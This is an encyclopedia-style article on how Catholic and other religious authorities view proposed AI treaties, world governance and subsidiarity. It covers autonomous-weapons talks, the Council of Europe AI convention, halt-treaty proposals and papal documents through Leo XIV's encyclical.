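# Religious and theological perspectives on AI treaties and global AI governance

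## The treaties under discussion and who speaks for a religion

Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed several kinds of international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and religious leaders and ordinary believers have taken sides on them. Popes Francis and Leo XIV have asked for binding international rules. Other Christians, most prominently the American investor Peter Thiel, warn that such rules could prepare the way for the kind of world government they associate with the Antichrist, the final opponent of Christ in Christian belief. Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and Bahá'í bodies and writers have also taken positions. The dispute is hard to follow, partly because people on both sides use "AI treaty" to mean quite different things, and partly because the statements they cite as "the Church's view" or "the Muslim view" differ greatly in authority.

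### What makes a rule binding

A binding treaty is an agreement that states accept as law between them. Most international texts on AI are declarations, codes of conduct or summit pledges, which commit governments politically but not legally.

States usually join a treaty in two steps. First, a representative signs it, which under the general law of treaties obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. The state then ratifies it after obtaining any approval its constitution requires, which in the United States is a vote of two thirds of the senators present. The full obligations apply to a state only after it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force, which normally requires a minimum number of ratifications. States that do not join have no obligations under the treaty.

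A treaty can be binding even if no one checks compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is as binding as the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for years after joining. Under the nuclear treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit declared sites and account for the material there. Verification through inspections, registers and monitoring gives a treaty practical force, but it is also the part that critics fear.

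Most treaties also let a party leave. A state may quit the nuclear treaty on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and in 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal. The right to leave matters to the religious argument because an arrangement that its members can abandon falls short of a world state, a single government with supreme coercive power over everyone.

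### Limits on autonomous weapons

The oldest current proposal concerns weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most others support.

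On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva stopped short of a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers such weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of governmental experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and the parties will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

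The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, though the Red Cross is closer to the legal position, because no state has yet agreed even to negotiate a binding text. The obstacle is reluctance among countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, rather than a lack of numbers, as AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots titled a notice *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes the same 98 more loosely, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

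### A general treaty on AI development and use

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a general AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each party must take measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including measures on transparency, oversight and accountability for harm. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, including arbitrary surveillance and censorship. The convention does not limit how capable an AI system may be.

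Under Article 3, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will rely on its existing AI Act. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

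These exemptions exclude armies, intelligence services and much of the work AI laboratories do before releasing a product. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce them. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that unclear duties for the private sector could defeat the convention's purpose, because so much AI development is in private hands. The security exemption is the troubling part for anyone who fears government surveillance, because the signatories condemn repressive uses of AI in the preamble but exempt the agencies best placed to engage in them, leaving only the limits that other international law already sets.

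The convention is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of about three months. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories and described the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. But the Dutch government's treaty database lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Union had signed twenty months earlier but needed the European Parliament's consent before it could ratify. Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the Union is not a member of the Council of Europe,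 at least four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states. The United States signed on the opening day, under President Biden, but has not ratified. China and Russia have not signed.

Shortly before the UN General Assembly met in September 2026, the heads of over twenty governments, most of them in Europe, called for binding rules to keep advanced AI safe. Neither the United States nor China joined them. President Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, then told the Security Council that the United States rejects any global system for controlling superintelligence, sees no case for pausing development, and thinks each country should make its own rules. Anadolu Ajansı reported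 his speech in *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

State Department official Jacob Helberg had already rejected a global framework in a June speech, before September, and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning conditions that let a country contribute to the next breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). These officials cited economic growth and national independence. Their reasons overlap with the religious case against world government, but a person can accept them without holding any view about the end of the world.

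China's position is softer, at least in public. Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's stance. But not opposing oversight falls well short of accepting inspectors, and China did not join the one appeal that used the word "binding".

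### A halt treaty on superintelligence

A halt treaty would go much further than either of these. Its parties would agree to stop or cap the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and would verify compliance, for example by inspecting data centres and registering advanced chips. Advocates outside government have written drafts, but states have not begun to negotiate one. They seem unlikely to do so soon, since Washington is opposed even to milder forms of oversight.

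Several recent appeals from within the industry resemble calls for a halt treaty but ask for less. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A halt treaty would need such tools too, but a government could build them without ever agreeing to a halt. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. His request created no international law. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported it.

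Most of the religious dispute concerns the worry that a body strong enough to enforce a serious limit on AI might also be strong enough to oppress people. Software copies easily and a state can hide a data centre, so an enforcer would need the power to inspect laboratories, track chips and punish violators. It would need that power nearly everywhere, because one exempt country could undo the whole effort. A ruler could use the same access and sanctions to silence opponents, who would have nowhere to flee. The worry barely applies to limits on autonomous weapons, which deny governments a means of killing, or to the Council of Europe's convention, which its parties carry out through their own laws. It applies fully to a halt treaty. But refusing a treaty does not remove the danger, since whoever built a superintelligence with no outside check might gain the same kind of power.

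### Who speaks for a religion

*Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 Leo XIV used a Vatican address to encourage the states about to meet in Geneva to take steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, and that he posted about AI on X the same day. For Catholics, a single address carries less weight than an encyclical, a formal teaching letter that is among the weightiest documents a pope ordinarily issues. The Second Vatican Council (1962–65) taught that Catholics owe a pope's teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will even when he does not claim to speak infallibly, and that they should judge what he intends by the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats a point, and how he words it. By these criteria, an address gains weight if it repeats what earlier popes have taught.

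Catholics also distinguish a moral principle from its application. The Vatican's doctrinal office acknowledged in its 1990 instruction *Donum Veritatis* that church interventions on current practical questions may contain deficiencies. So a Catholic can accept that a human must remain responsible for every decision to kill and still doubt that a particular treaty would achieve this. Rejecting the principle itself would be much harder to reconcile with church teaching.

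The Holy See, the pope's governing body, is also unusual because it can join treaties itself. It is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and took part in the talks on the Council of Europe's convention, though Overheid.nl does not list it among the signatories.

Other churches mostly speak through meetings. A synod is a church's governing assembly, and its resolutions are the church's official view until a later session changes them. How far church resolutions bind members varies widely. Those of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, record the delegates' opinion and have no power over local congregations, which govern themselves. The World Council of Churches cannot legislate for its member churches. The Orthodox churches each have their own synod, and the Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople ranks first in honour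 among their leaders but cannot command the others.

A fatwa is a legal opinion that a qualified Muslim scholar gives in answer to a question, though newspapers often treat it as a decree. Unlike a court judgment, it is ordinarily not binding. In Sunni Islam, another scholar may answer the same question differently, and believers may follow either answer. Fatwas are more binding among Twelver Shia Muslims, because a believer chooses a senior jurist and then follows that jurist's rulings. A fatwa on AI is therefore good evidence of how one scholar or institution reasons from Islamic law, but weak evidence of what Muslims in general believe.

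Joint appeals signed by leaders of several religions have a different weakness. The signatories seldom have authority to commit their communities, and the wording has to suit all of them, so the text tends to stay general. An appeal for "ethical AI" with fifty signatures may contain no position on a binding treaty. A theologian's essay commits only its author, but it may contain the most careful argument on the subject and should be answered on its merits. Thiel holds no church office, so his lectures are not a Christian teaching on AI treaties, but they too should be answered on their merits.

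Statements within a single tradition can be roughly ranked by authority, with formal teaching by its highest office first, then resolutions of its governing assemblies, speeches by its leaders, and individual essays. This ranking does not carry over from one religion to another. Judaism has had no central court for some sixteen centuries, and rabbis argue through written rulings that other rabbis may reject. Hinduism has no body that could issue a common position. Buddhist orders answer to their own national or monastic authorities, and even the Dalai Lama speaks for only part of the Tibetan Buddhist world. Bahá'ís elect a Universal House of Justice whose decisions they regard as binding, so they have a clearer official voice than Hindus, although there are only a few million Bahá'ís and more than a billion Hindus. A claim that "Hindus support an AI treaty" could rest only on a survey or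 on a named organisation speaking for its own members.

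## Catholic teaching on world authority

Popes have called for a public authority with worldwide reach for more than sixty years, since long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. They made the case in encyclicals, first about war and later about finance and the climate. The authority they propose would deal only with problems that no single state can solve, and they have always distinguished it from a world state. Some Catholic critics doubt that this distinction would hold in practice.

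The idea of a world authority is older than the encyclical people usually cite for it. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, traces it to Benedict XV, who during the First World War wanted arbitration to replace armies, and to Pius XII, who in his 1944 Christmas message called for a peacekeeping organ "invested by common consent with supreme power" to stop aggression early.

### John XXIII's argument

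The full argument first appeared in *Pacem in Terris* (John XXIII, 1963), issued in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. *Pacem in Terris* begins from the claim that all people are equal in natural dignity and so form one family. They therefore share a common good, meaning the social conditions that allow people to flourish, which is wider than the good of any one nation. John thought rulers had once been able to look after this common good well enough through diplomacy and treaties, but that the problems had grown too large, above all the problem of keeping the peace. He did not blame this on a lack of sincerity. Rulers could meet as often as they liked, but because they were legally equal, none of them had the authority to settle the matter.

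John next argued that public authority exists to secure the common good, and that morality requires it to be able to do so. To address worldwide problems, it therefore needs "power, organization and means co-extensive with these problems". He concluded that the moral order itself demands some general authority of this kind.

He then said that all nations must consent to the authority and that powerful ones may not impose it. He added that nations are right to resist an authority they did not freely accept. The authority's special aim must be to protect human rights. It may not limit states' sphere of action or take over their functions, because its purpose is to create conditions in which they can do their work more securely. Earlier in the letter he called for a ban on nuclear weapons and for disarmament under "an effective system of mutual control", which diplomats would now call verification.

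The weakest premise is that treaties no longer suffice. *Laudato Si'* (Francis, 2015) credits the Vienna Convention and its Montreal Protocol with bringing the thinning of the ozone layer close to a solution, and praises the on-site visits under the convention on trade in endangered species. These are ordinary treaties with good procedures for implementing them. John's conclusion can also be read as claiming more than his premises support. If every worldwide problem needs an authority with matching reach, it follows that each problem should have some authority, but not that a single authority should handle them all.

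### Subsidiarity and a shared river

The limit that John placed on the world authority is called subsidiarity. Pius XI (1931) formulated it in *Quadragesimo Anno*, when Mussolini ruled Italy. He called it an injustice and a grave evil to hand a higher body "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do". The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin for "help", and Pius wrote that every social body should help its members and "never destroy and absorb them". He feared a society that had lost its guilds and associations, leaving little between the individual and the state.

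Subsidiarity can justify moving a task to a higher authority, although people often quote it as a rule for small government. Pius conceded that small associations could no longer do many tasks because conditions had changed, and he expected a state relieved of minor business to act more powerfully on the tasks only it could do. Commonweal's *In Defense of Politics* makes a similar point to Catholics who dislike the United Nations, arguing that the state is too big for some functions and too small for others.

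A river that crosses a border illustrates how subsidiarity divides responsibility among levels of authority. A village on its bank can decide who fishes where, how farmers take turns at the irrigation channel and when to repair the landing stage. It cannot stop a tannery thirty kilometres upstream from polluting the water, so the state licenses factories, limits sewage and gives the villagers a court to go to. If the village needs a treatment plant and cannot afford one, then under subsidiarity the state should help pay for it and let the village run it. The state cannot decide alone how much water its upstream neighbour lets through in a dry summer, so the two countries need an agreement, with gauges at the border that both can read and perhaps a joint commission.

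This leaves rather little for a world body to do. It could uphold a general rule that no country may poison its neighbour's water, supply an arbitrator if talks fail, and help a poor country buy gauges. It should not allocate the water, because the two countries can do that themselves. Francis comes close to this division in *Laudato Si'*, where he wants states to respect each other's sovereignty but also agree on ways to avert regional disasters.

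The river is an easy case because the people it affects live in its basin. Greenhouse gases have no such boundary, and a superintelligence built in one country could do harm in all the others. Here subsidiarity itself supports a worldwide body, at least for the part of the problem that states cannot handle.

### From Benedict XVI to Francis

The most ambitious call for a world authority came during the financial crisis, when Benedict XVI (2009) wrote in section 67 of *Caritas in Veritate* of an "urgent need of a true world political authority". He wanted it to manage the global economy, bring about disarmament and food security, protect the environment and regulate migration, with "the authority to ensure compliance with its decisions from all parties". Governments are very reluctant to give up control of some of these tasks, such as regulating migration. Thiel cites Benedict in his lectures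 on the Antichrist.

Yet Benedict had already warned, in section 57, against "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature". To avoid it, he wanted several layers of authority that work together, with subsidiarity throughout. He required subsidiarity again in section 67, adding that the authority must be regulated by law and practise solidarity, the commitment of people to one another's good. Fink (2010), in *Charity in Truth*, complained that news stories had left out the sentence after the famous request, and so gave the impression that Benedict wanted one-world government.

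The English translation added to the alarm because in it Benedict hopes that the family of nations can "acquire real teeth". Other versions have "real concreteness", according to Philip Booth, a professor of finance and ethics who wrote about papal teaching on global governance in the *Catholic Herald* in 2020. The discrepancy makes little difference, since later in the same section Benedict asks for the power to secure compliance.

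In 2011 a Vatican department, the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, published a document extending the idea to the reform of international finance. Front Porch Republic's *Catholic Teaching and Global Political Authority* (2011) drew readers' attention to it. Francis then repeated Benedict's sentence about a world political authority in section 175 of *Laudato Si'*. He added that such an authority was needed because nation states are losing power, and finance and business now cross borders so easily that they tend to prevail over politics. He asked for international institutions that can impose sanctions, with officials whom governments appoint fairly and by agreement. His example was the 1992 Rio summit, whose environmental accords he thought states had implemented poorly because the accords lacked oversight, periodic review and penalties. Such an authority would check companies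 as well as states, and Leo XIV has since applied subsidiarity to AI companies.

Five years later, in *Fratelli Tutti* (2020), Francis was more guarded. He wrote in section 172 that a world authority "regulated by law" need not be a personal one, but should at least promote "more effective world organizations" with the power to provide for the global common good, end hunger and poverty, and defend human rights. In the next section, he asked for clear legal limits to prevent a few countries from capturing these bodies or forcing their culture on weaker nations. He also quoted an earlier Vatican compendium, which describes the international community as resting on each member state's sovereignty, "without bonds of subordination" that limit its independence.

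Sovereign states are subordinate to nobody, so an institution could most likely impose sanctions on them only with their consent. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts its penalties in advance, and Francis also insists that states keep their agreements and prefers treaties among many states. On this reading, his world authority is little more than a set of well-enforced treaties.

In *Laudate Deum*, a letter on the climate that ranks below an encyclical, Francis (2023) warned against confusing cooperation among states with an authority "concentrated in one person or in an elite with excessive power". He still wanted organisations with "real authority", but he put much of his hope in pressure from civil society, citing the campaign against anti-personnel mines, in which it achieved what the United Nations could not. He wanted binding commitments on energy to be "efficient, obligatory and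 readily monitored". Vatican News (2023) described his vision as multipolar and said that his suggestions also apply to war.

Readers still disagree about how much world authority Francis meant to endorse. Booth found him, if anything, more cautious than his predecessors. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, quotes section 172 of *Fratelli Tutti* in support of substantial reform of the United Nations. Booth's reading better fits the wording of that 2020 encyclical. But in 2015 Francis had endorsed Benedict's call for a world political authority, and Catholics who want a world federation can still cite that endorsement.

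### Objections from Catholics

George Weigel, the American biographer of John Paul II, attacked *Caritas in Veritate* within days of its publication. In a *National Review* essay, reprinted in full in Connor's *The Politicization of the Magisterium by Ideology* (2009), he invited readers to mark Benedict's own passages in gold and those reflecting the ideas of the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace in red, and he placed the world authority among the red. Weigel suggested that Benedict may have included such material to keep the peace in his household. He also complained that the encyclical did not explain how the authority would operate. He called the idea a "fantasy" and found it puzzling that the Vatican would hold it after its battles at the United Nations over the protection of life and religious freedom.

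The argument about authorship is weak. Michael Sean Winters replied in America, a Jesuit magazine, that the whole encyclical bears the pope's signature and that Weigel had no standing to sort it into parts. An even better reply is that popes before and after Benedict raised the same idea, so Catholics can hardly attribute it to advisers. John XXIII asked for a world authority in 1963. John Paul II, whose teaching Weigel holds up as the model, asked in his peace message for 2003 whether it was time for "a new constitutional organization of the human family", words that America (2003) quoted in an editorial. Francis repeated Benedict's request in 2015.

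Weigel's complaint about mechanics is harder to answer, because the popes do not explain, in the sections where they ask for a world authority, how it would vote, who would pay for it or who could dismiss its officials. Booth suggests that the Church should perhaps lay down principles and leave the design to lay people with the right expertise. Weigel himself relied on this distinction between principle and application in a follow-up for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington think tank, where he wrote that one must ask of any policy whether it will work or make matters worse (EPPC, 2009). The distinction is a reasonable defence of the popes, but it is awkward for treaty advocates, because it allows a Catholic to accept the doctrine of world authority and still reject a particular body.

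The record of the United Nations troubles even sympathetic Catholics. Williams (2010), in *Global Governance and the Universal Common Good*, lists it among the causes of the outcry against Benedict's proposal. Booth, who accepts the need for global institutions, deplores what he sees as a strong pro-abortion culture at the UN and thinks international financial regulators made the 2008 crisis more likely. Francis answers that states can fix the UN's faults together. A critic could reply that a body answerable to all nations will tend to follow the morals of the majority, and only about one person in six is Catholic. Francis wanted legal limits to prevent "cultural impositions", but someone would have to enforce those limits.

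The Acton Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has made a more theological objection. An essay in its Religion & Liberty Online, written after Francis's death, calls his support for supranational governance "a theological and biblical error" because such governance treats a human being as a subject to be managed. Many large bureaucracies do treat people this way, but the criticism is unfair to papal teaching. John made the rights of the person the special aim of the world authority, and Benedict based subsidiarity on the idea that every person has something to give.

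The most serious objection to a world state is that nobody could escape it. *The Pope and Global Tyranny*, published by the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, predicts that any such state would begin or end as a tyranny, because its officials would face no check if people could not leave. It concedes that this view may be "too Augustinian", meaning too pessimistic about human rulers. It also doubts that Pope Benedict wanted a world state, citing his insistence on subsidiarity. If the danger is real, avoiding tyranny depends heavily on how well subsidiarity works.

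### Whether subsidiarity can restrain a world body

Suppose the two countries on the river set up a water authority that can overrule them both. Its charter lets it act only where they cannot. A few years later, its engineers find that village wells lower the groundwater that feeds the river, so the authority begins to license wells. It then regulates fertiliser, and later the choice of crops. The engineers are right about the hydrology each time. But if the authority itself decides when the villages and the states are unable to act, the charter places no limit on it, even if its officials act in good faith throughout.

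John XXIII assigned to the world authority those problems that "must be considered too difficult for the rulers of individual States", but he did not say who should decide which problems are too difficult.

The European Union's members made subsidiarity a legal rule in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, and the Union's Court of Justice rules on breaches. In the first thirty years, the court annulled no law on that ground. Since 2009, national parliaments have also been able to object to proposed laws. If enough of them do, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may keep it. Parliaments reached the threshold three times between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew one proposal, while denying any breach of subsidiarity, and kept the other two. In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court, which is outside the Union's institutions, imposed a firmer check by ruling that the European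 Central Bank had overstepped its powers in buying bonds.

This record suggests that a rule about who should do what is not enough. Howse and Nicolaïdis, scholars of law and international relations, likewise dispute that the legitimacy of global governance depends primarily on allocating powers properly. Papal writings also support this conclusion. Pius XI wrote that economic dictatorship "cannot curb and rule itself", and the reasoning applies equally to political power. In section 171 of *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis wrote that no person or group may consider itself absolute, and that one way to limit power is to spread it among many holders under a system of law. For a world body, this would mean at least a separate court and a written list of powers, with member states keeping control of money and police. Subsidiarity cannot replace the judges, but it would give them a standard to apply.

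Another possibility is a world body that only judges. First Things' *Contradictions of World Govt* discusses the Anglican theologian Oliver O'Donovan, who describes an internationalism that seeks "a seat of judgment" among independent nations, not a world government. Such a body would be much less dangerous than a world government because it would have no force of its own. But judges can also exceed their authority. The precedent O'Donovan gives is the medieval papacy, which claimed a disputed right to depose rulers.

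Outside checks also make a world authority easier to defy. Benedict wanted all parties to comply, but a government that can withhold its money or leave can escape a ruling it dislikes. The best compromise is probably a body with strong powers over very few things, which is closer to Francis's several organisations than to Benedict's single authority with its long list of tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency is roughly such a body. It has no army, depends on its members' contributions, and has to refer violations to the Security Council. Few people fear it as a tyranny, but it could not stop North Korea from testing a bomb three years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

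## What Popes Francis and Leo XIV ask of AI governance

In December 2023, Francis asked governments for a binding treaty on AI. Leo XIV, who succeeded him in May 2025, has since devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. In its passages on governance, he asks for laws, international institutions and slower development, but does not repeat Francis's call for a treaty. Both popes have pressed states to ban weapons that kill without a human decision.

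### Francis's request for a treaty

The Vatican started with a voluntary pledge, the Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry, according to Crux's *On AI, Leo XIV wants the Church to listen and to speak* (2025). More companies, universities and governments joined later. The signatories accepted principles such as transparency and impartiality, but nobody can penalise a company that ignores them.

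Less than four years later, Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, urged states to agree on "a binding international treaty" covering the development and use of AI. This was his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. Popes have issued a message for the day every year since 1968, and they address it to heads of state and other religious leaders as well as to Catholics. The Vatican news service's report, Zengarini (2023), *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI*, mentions the call for a treaty in its opening summary.

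Francis's main reason for a treaty was that AI operates on a global scale. He wrote that each state must regulate its use at home, but international organisations can do much to help states reach, apply and enforce agreements. He cited the passages of *Fratelli Tutti* on world authority in a footnote, so he evidently saw the treaty as an application of that older Catholic teaching.

Francis gave another reason earlier in the message: one cannot simply presume that AI's designers will act ethically. The effects of an AI system depend partly on the aims and interests of its owners, and he thought the desire for profit and the thirst for power threatened freedom. He therefore wanted public bodies to examine the ethical issues and protect the rights of people who use AI or are affected by it. This went considerably further than the 2020 pledge, which depended on the goodwill he now thought insufficient.

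Most of the harms he listed are ordinary. An AI system might, for example, decide who gets a mortgage, a job or political asylum. He argued that such systems remove several layers of human judgment between the rule and the person, so a single error can spread to thousands of cases. He also mentioned disinformation, election interference, lost jobs, and terrorists obtaining sophisticated weapons.

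Francis asked for a general treaty on AI and left its content mostly open. He said it should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and leave room for the initiatives of individuals and groups. Its drafters should listen to the poor and the powerless, who often go unheard in global decisions. He mentioned enforcement but did not describe an inspectorate or penalties, and he proposed no limit on how capable an AI system may be. Campaigners for a halt treaty can therefore cite this message in support of binding law, but not in support of stopping superintelligence.

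Francis needed to say more to show that a global technology requires a global treaty. Mobile phones are everywhere, and countries manage them with technical standards and their own laws. If a bank in Lyon refuses a mortgage because of a biased algorithm, a French court can deal with it, and under subsidiarity the case should stay there. A treaty becomes necessary when a state cannot protect its people alone. That is true of weapons, and of any AI system that could do serious harm far from where its developer built it. It may also be true when a small country wants to regulate a company that can threaten to withdraw its services. Francis did not separate the harms that states can handle alone from those they cannot, so his message makes a better case for a treaty on some harms than for one covering AI "in its many forms".

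Francis repeated the request in January 2024, in his message for the World Day of Social Communications, adding that regulation alone is not enough. The repetition gives it somewhat more weight for Catholics, although neither message has the authority of an encyclical.

The Council of Europe's convention meets part of Francis's request, although it exempts national defence and gives each party discretion over how to cover private companies. The Holy See helped to negotiate the convention but has not signed it, which should be awkward for treaty advocates who rely on Francis. The Holy See could sign it and still ask for a stronger treaty, even if its diplomats consider this one too weak to be what Francis wanted.

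### The warning of "technological dictatorship"

People who favour regulation like to quote Francis's statement in the same message that humanity, in seeking an "absolute freedom", risks falling into a "technological dictatorship". It sounds like a warning about what happens if governments leave technology companies alone.

In context, the phrase means something different. Francis was writing about the "sense of limit". He warned that human beings, who are mortal, may lose control of themselves if they try to overcome every limit through technology, out of an obsessive desire to control everything. His remedy there was to accept one's limits as a creature. He did not mention the treaty until four sections later, and did not connect it to the dictatorship.

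A few sentences later, however, Francis turned to political power, warning that knowledge and wealth could accumulate in the hands of a few, with grave risks for democratic societies. In the next section he discussed surveillance and social credit systems, which score people on their behaviour and so create "a ranking among citizens". He objected that people are more than a set of data, and that an algorithm should never take away a person's chance to change and leave the past behind. He wanted government authorities, as well as the producers and users of these systems, to bear clear legal responsibility for such manipulation and control.

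In these passages, Francis saw the beginnings of authoritarian control in AI itself, when no law restrains its owners or the officials who use it. Opponents of an AI treaty worry that binding rules will lead to such control.

Not every treaty would make people freer. An agreement to give up social credit scoring would reduce each government's power over its citizens, but an agreement to inspect every large data centre and keep a register of who uses it would give governments more power, perhaps for a very good reason. Francis's warning clearly supports the first agreement but gives only qualified support to the second, because he feared misuse of data by governments as well as by companies.

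### Two Vatican texts of 2025

In January 2025, with Francis's approval, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Most of it is about what human intelligence is and why machines do not have it. *Antiqua et Nova* draws repeatedly on the peace message and calls for regulation that keeps companies and other legal entities accountable for what their AI systems do. It also expresses concern that a few powerful companies control the main applications, and it asks regulators to watch for excessive surveillance.

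*Antiqua et Nova* is more definite about war. It recalls that Francis called for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons and said at the G7 summit in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It also takes seriously some researchers' concern that AI could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. But it does not develop Francis's proposal for a general treaty or set out terms for one.

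An appeal from September 2025 went much further, though it has much less authority. Scientists and public figures, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, prepared it for a World Meeting on Human Fraternity at the Vatican. They asked that AI never make life-and-death decisions, and that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public has consented. Such a ban would achieve little unless all the leading AI countries observed it, so the signatories were in effect asking for much of what a halt treaty would contain.

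The appeal is good evidence that people close to the Vatican have welcomed advocates of a halt, and that those advocates want the Church's support. It does not establish the Vatican's position, because the pope did not issue it and many of its signatories are not Catholic.

### What Leo asks for in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, both spoke at its presentation ten days later. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, published by the American bishops' conference (USCCB), attributes Olah's invitation partly to the "Minerva Dialogues", in which church leaders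 and Silicon Valley executives have met for nearly a decade.

The encyclical's requests about governance are spread across a letter that is not mainly about policy. In paragraph 64 Leo asks for international institutions that respect the diversity of peoples. This continues Francis's worry about "cultural impositions" and is connected with Leo's use of the Tower of Babel elsewhere in the letter. In the case of AI, people of nearly any culture could accept an international body requiring developers to check whether their systems would help someone build a biological weapon, but if that body decided what an AI system may tell a child about God or marriage, it would be imposing one culture's answer on the rest.

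In paragraphs 71 and 72, Leo applies subsidiarity to technology companies, which he treats as the new "highest level". This is probably the encyclical's most original idea about governance, because Catholics have usually applied subsidiarity to the state, as the higher authority that might take over the work of families, associations and towns.

For example, a regional hospital might buy an AI system from a company on another continent to read its X-rays. The company could help the hospital do its own work better by letting the doctors see where the system makes errors, adjust it to their patients and take their records to a competitor. Or it could change the system without telling anyone, withhold the records, and sell so cheaply that the hospital stops training radiologists. After ten years of this, the hospital would no longer be able to read an X-ray by itself. It would have lost a task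 it once did well, as Pius XI feared would happen under an overbearing state, but to a company rather than a government.

Treating a company as a higher level raises a difficulty. A state has duties under a constitution, and its citizens can take it to court or vote it out, but the hospital can do neither to its supplier. Someone therefore has to make the company respect subsidiarity. The state is the obvious candidate, though in Leo's picture it may be weaker than the company. A large country can probably manage alone, and the members of the European Union can manage jointly, but a small country would need help from others. Leo's idea can therefore lead to international rules without starting from a world authority, because the companies operate in many countries while each government's reach ends at its own borders.

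In paragraph 106 he asks for legal frameworks and a slower pace. The slower pace is harder to achieve because laboratories compete. Even if two laboratories would both prefer to test their systems for longer, one that waits alone loses customers and investors, so each hurries for fear of the other. A law can slow them both if they are in the same country, but otherwise their governments need an understanding and probably some way to check that each side is keeping to it. A Catholic who takes the call for a slower pace seriously therefore has a reason to favour at least a limited agreement among the countries with leading laboratories.

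Leo asked for slower AI development two months before employees of AI companies made a related appeal in "Pacing the Frontier". Neither he nor the employees asked for a permanent stop. Leo does not say how much slower development should be, so a government could claim to have complied by adding a few weeks of testing.

In paragraph 107, he turns to the limits of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend and on values their developers have chosen. A system could follow its owner's wishes perfectly and still be dangerous if the owner is a dictator, or a company that wants to make its users dependent. Somebody has to choose the values, and the people who live with the results have usually had no part in the choice. Francis had already refused to rely on the ethical commitment of designers. Solving alignment, which engineers often present as the central safety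 problem, would not answer Francis's concern. In one respect it would make the concern more serious, because an obedient machine gives more power to whoever commands it.

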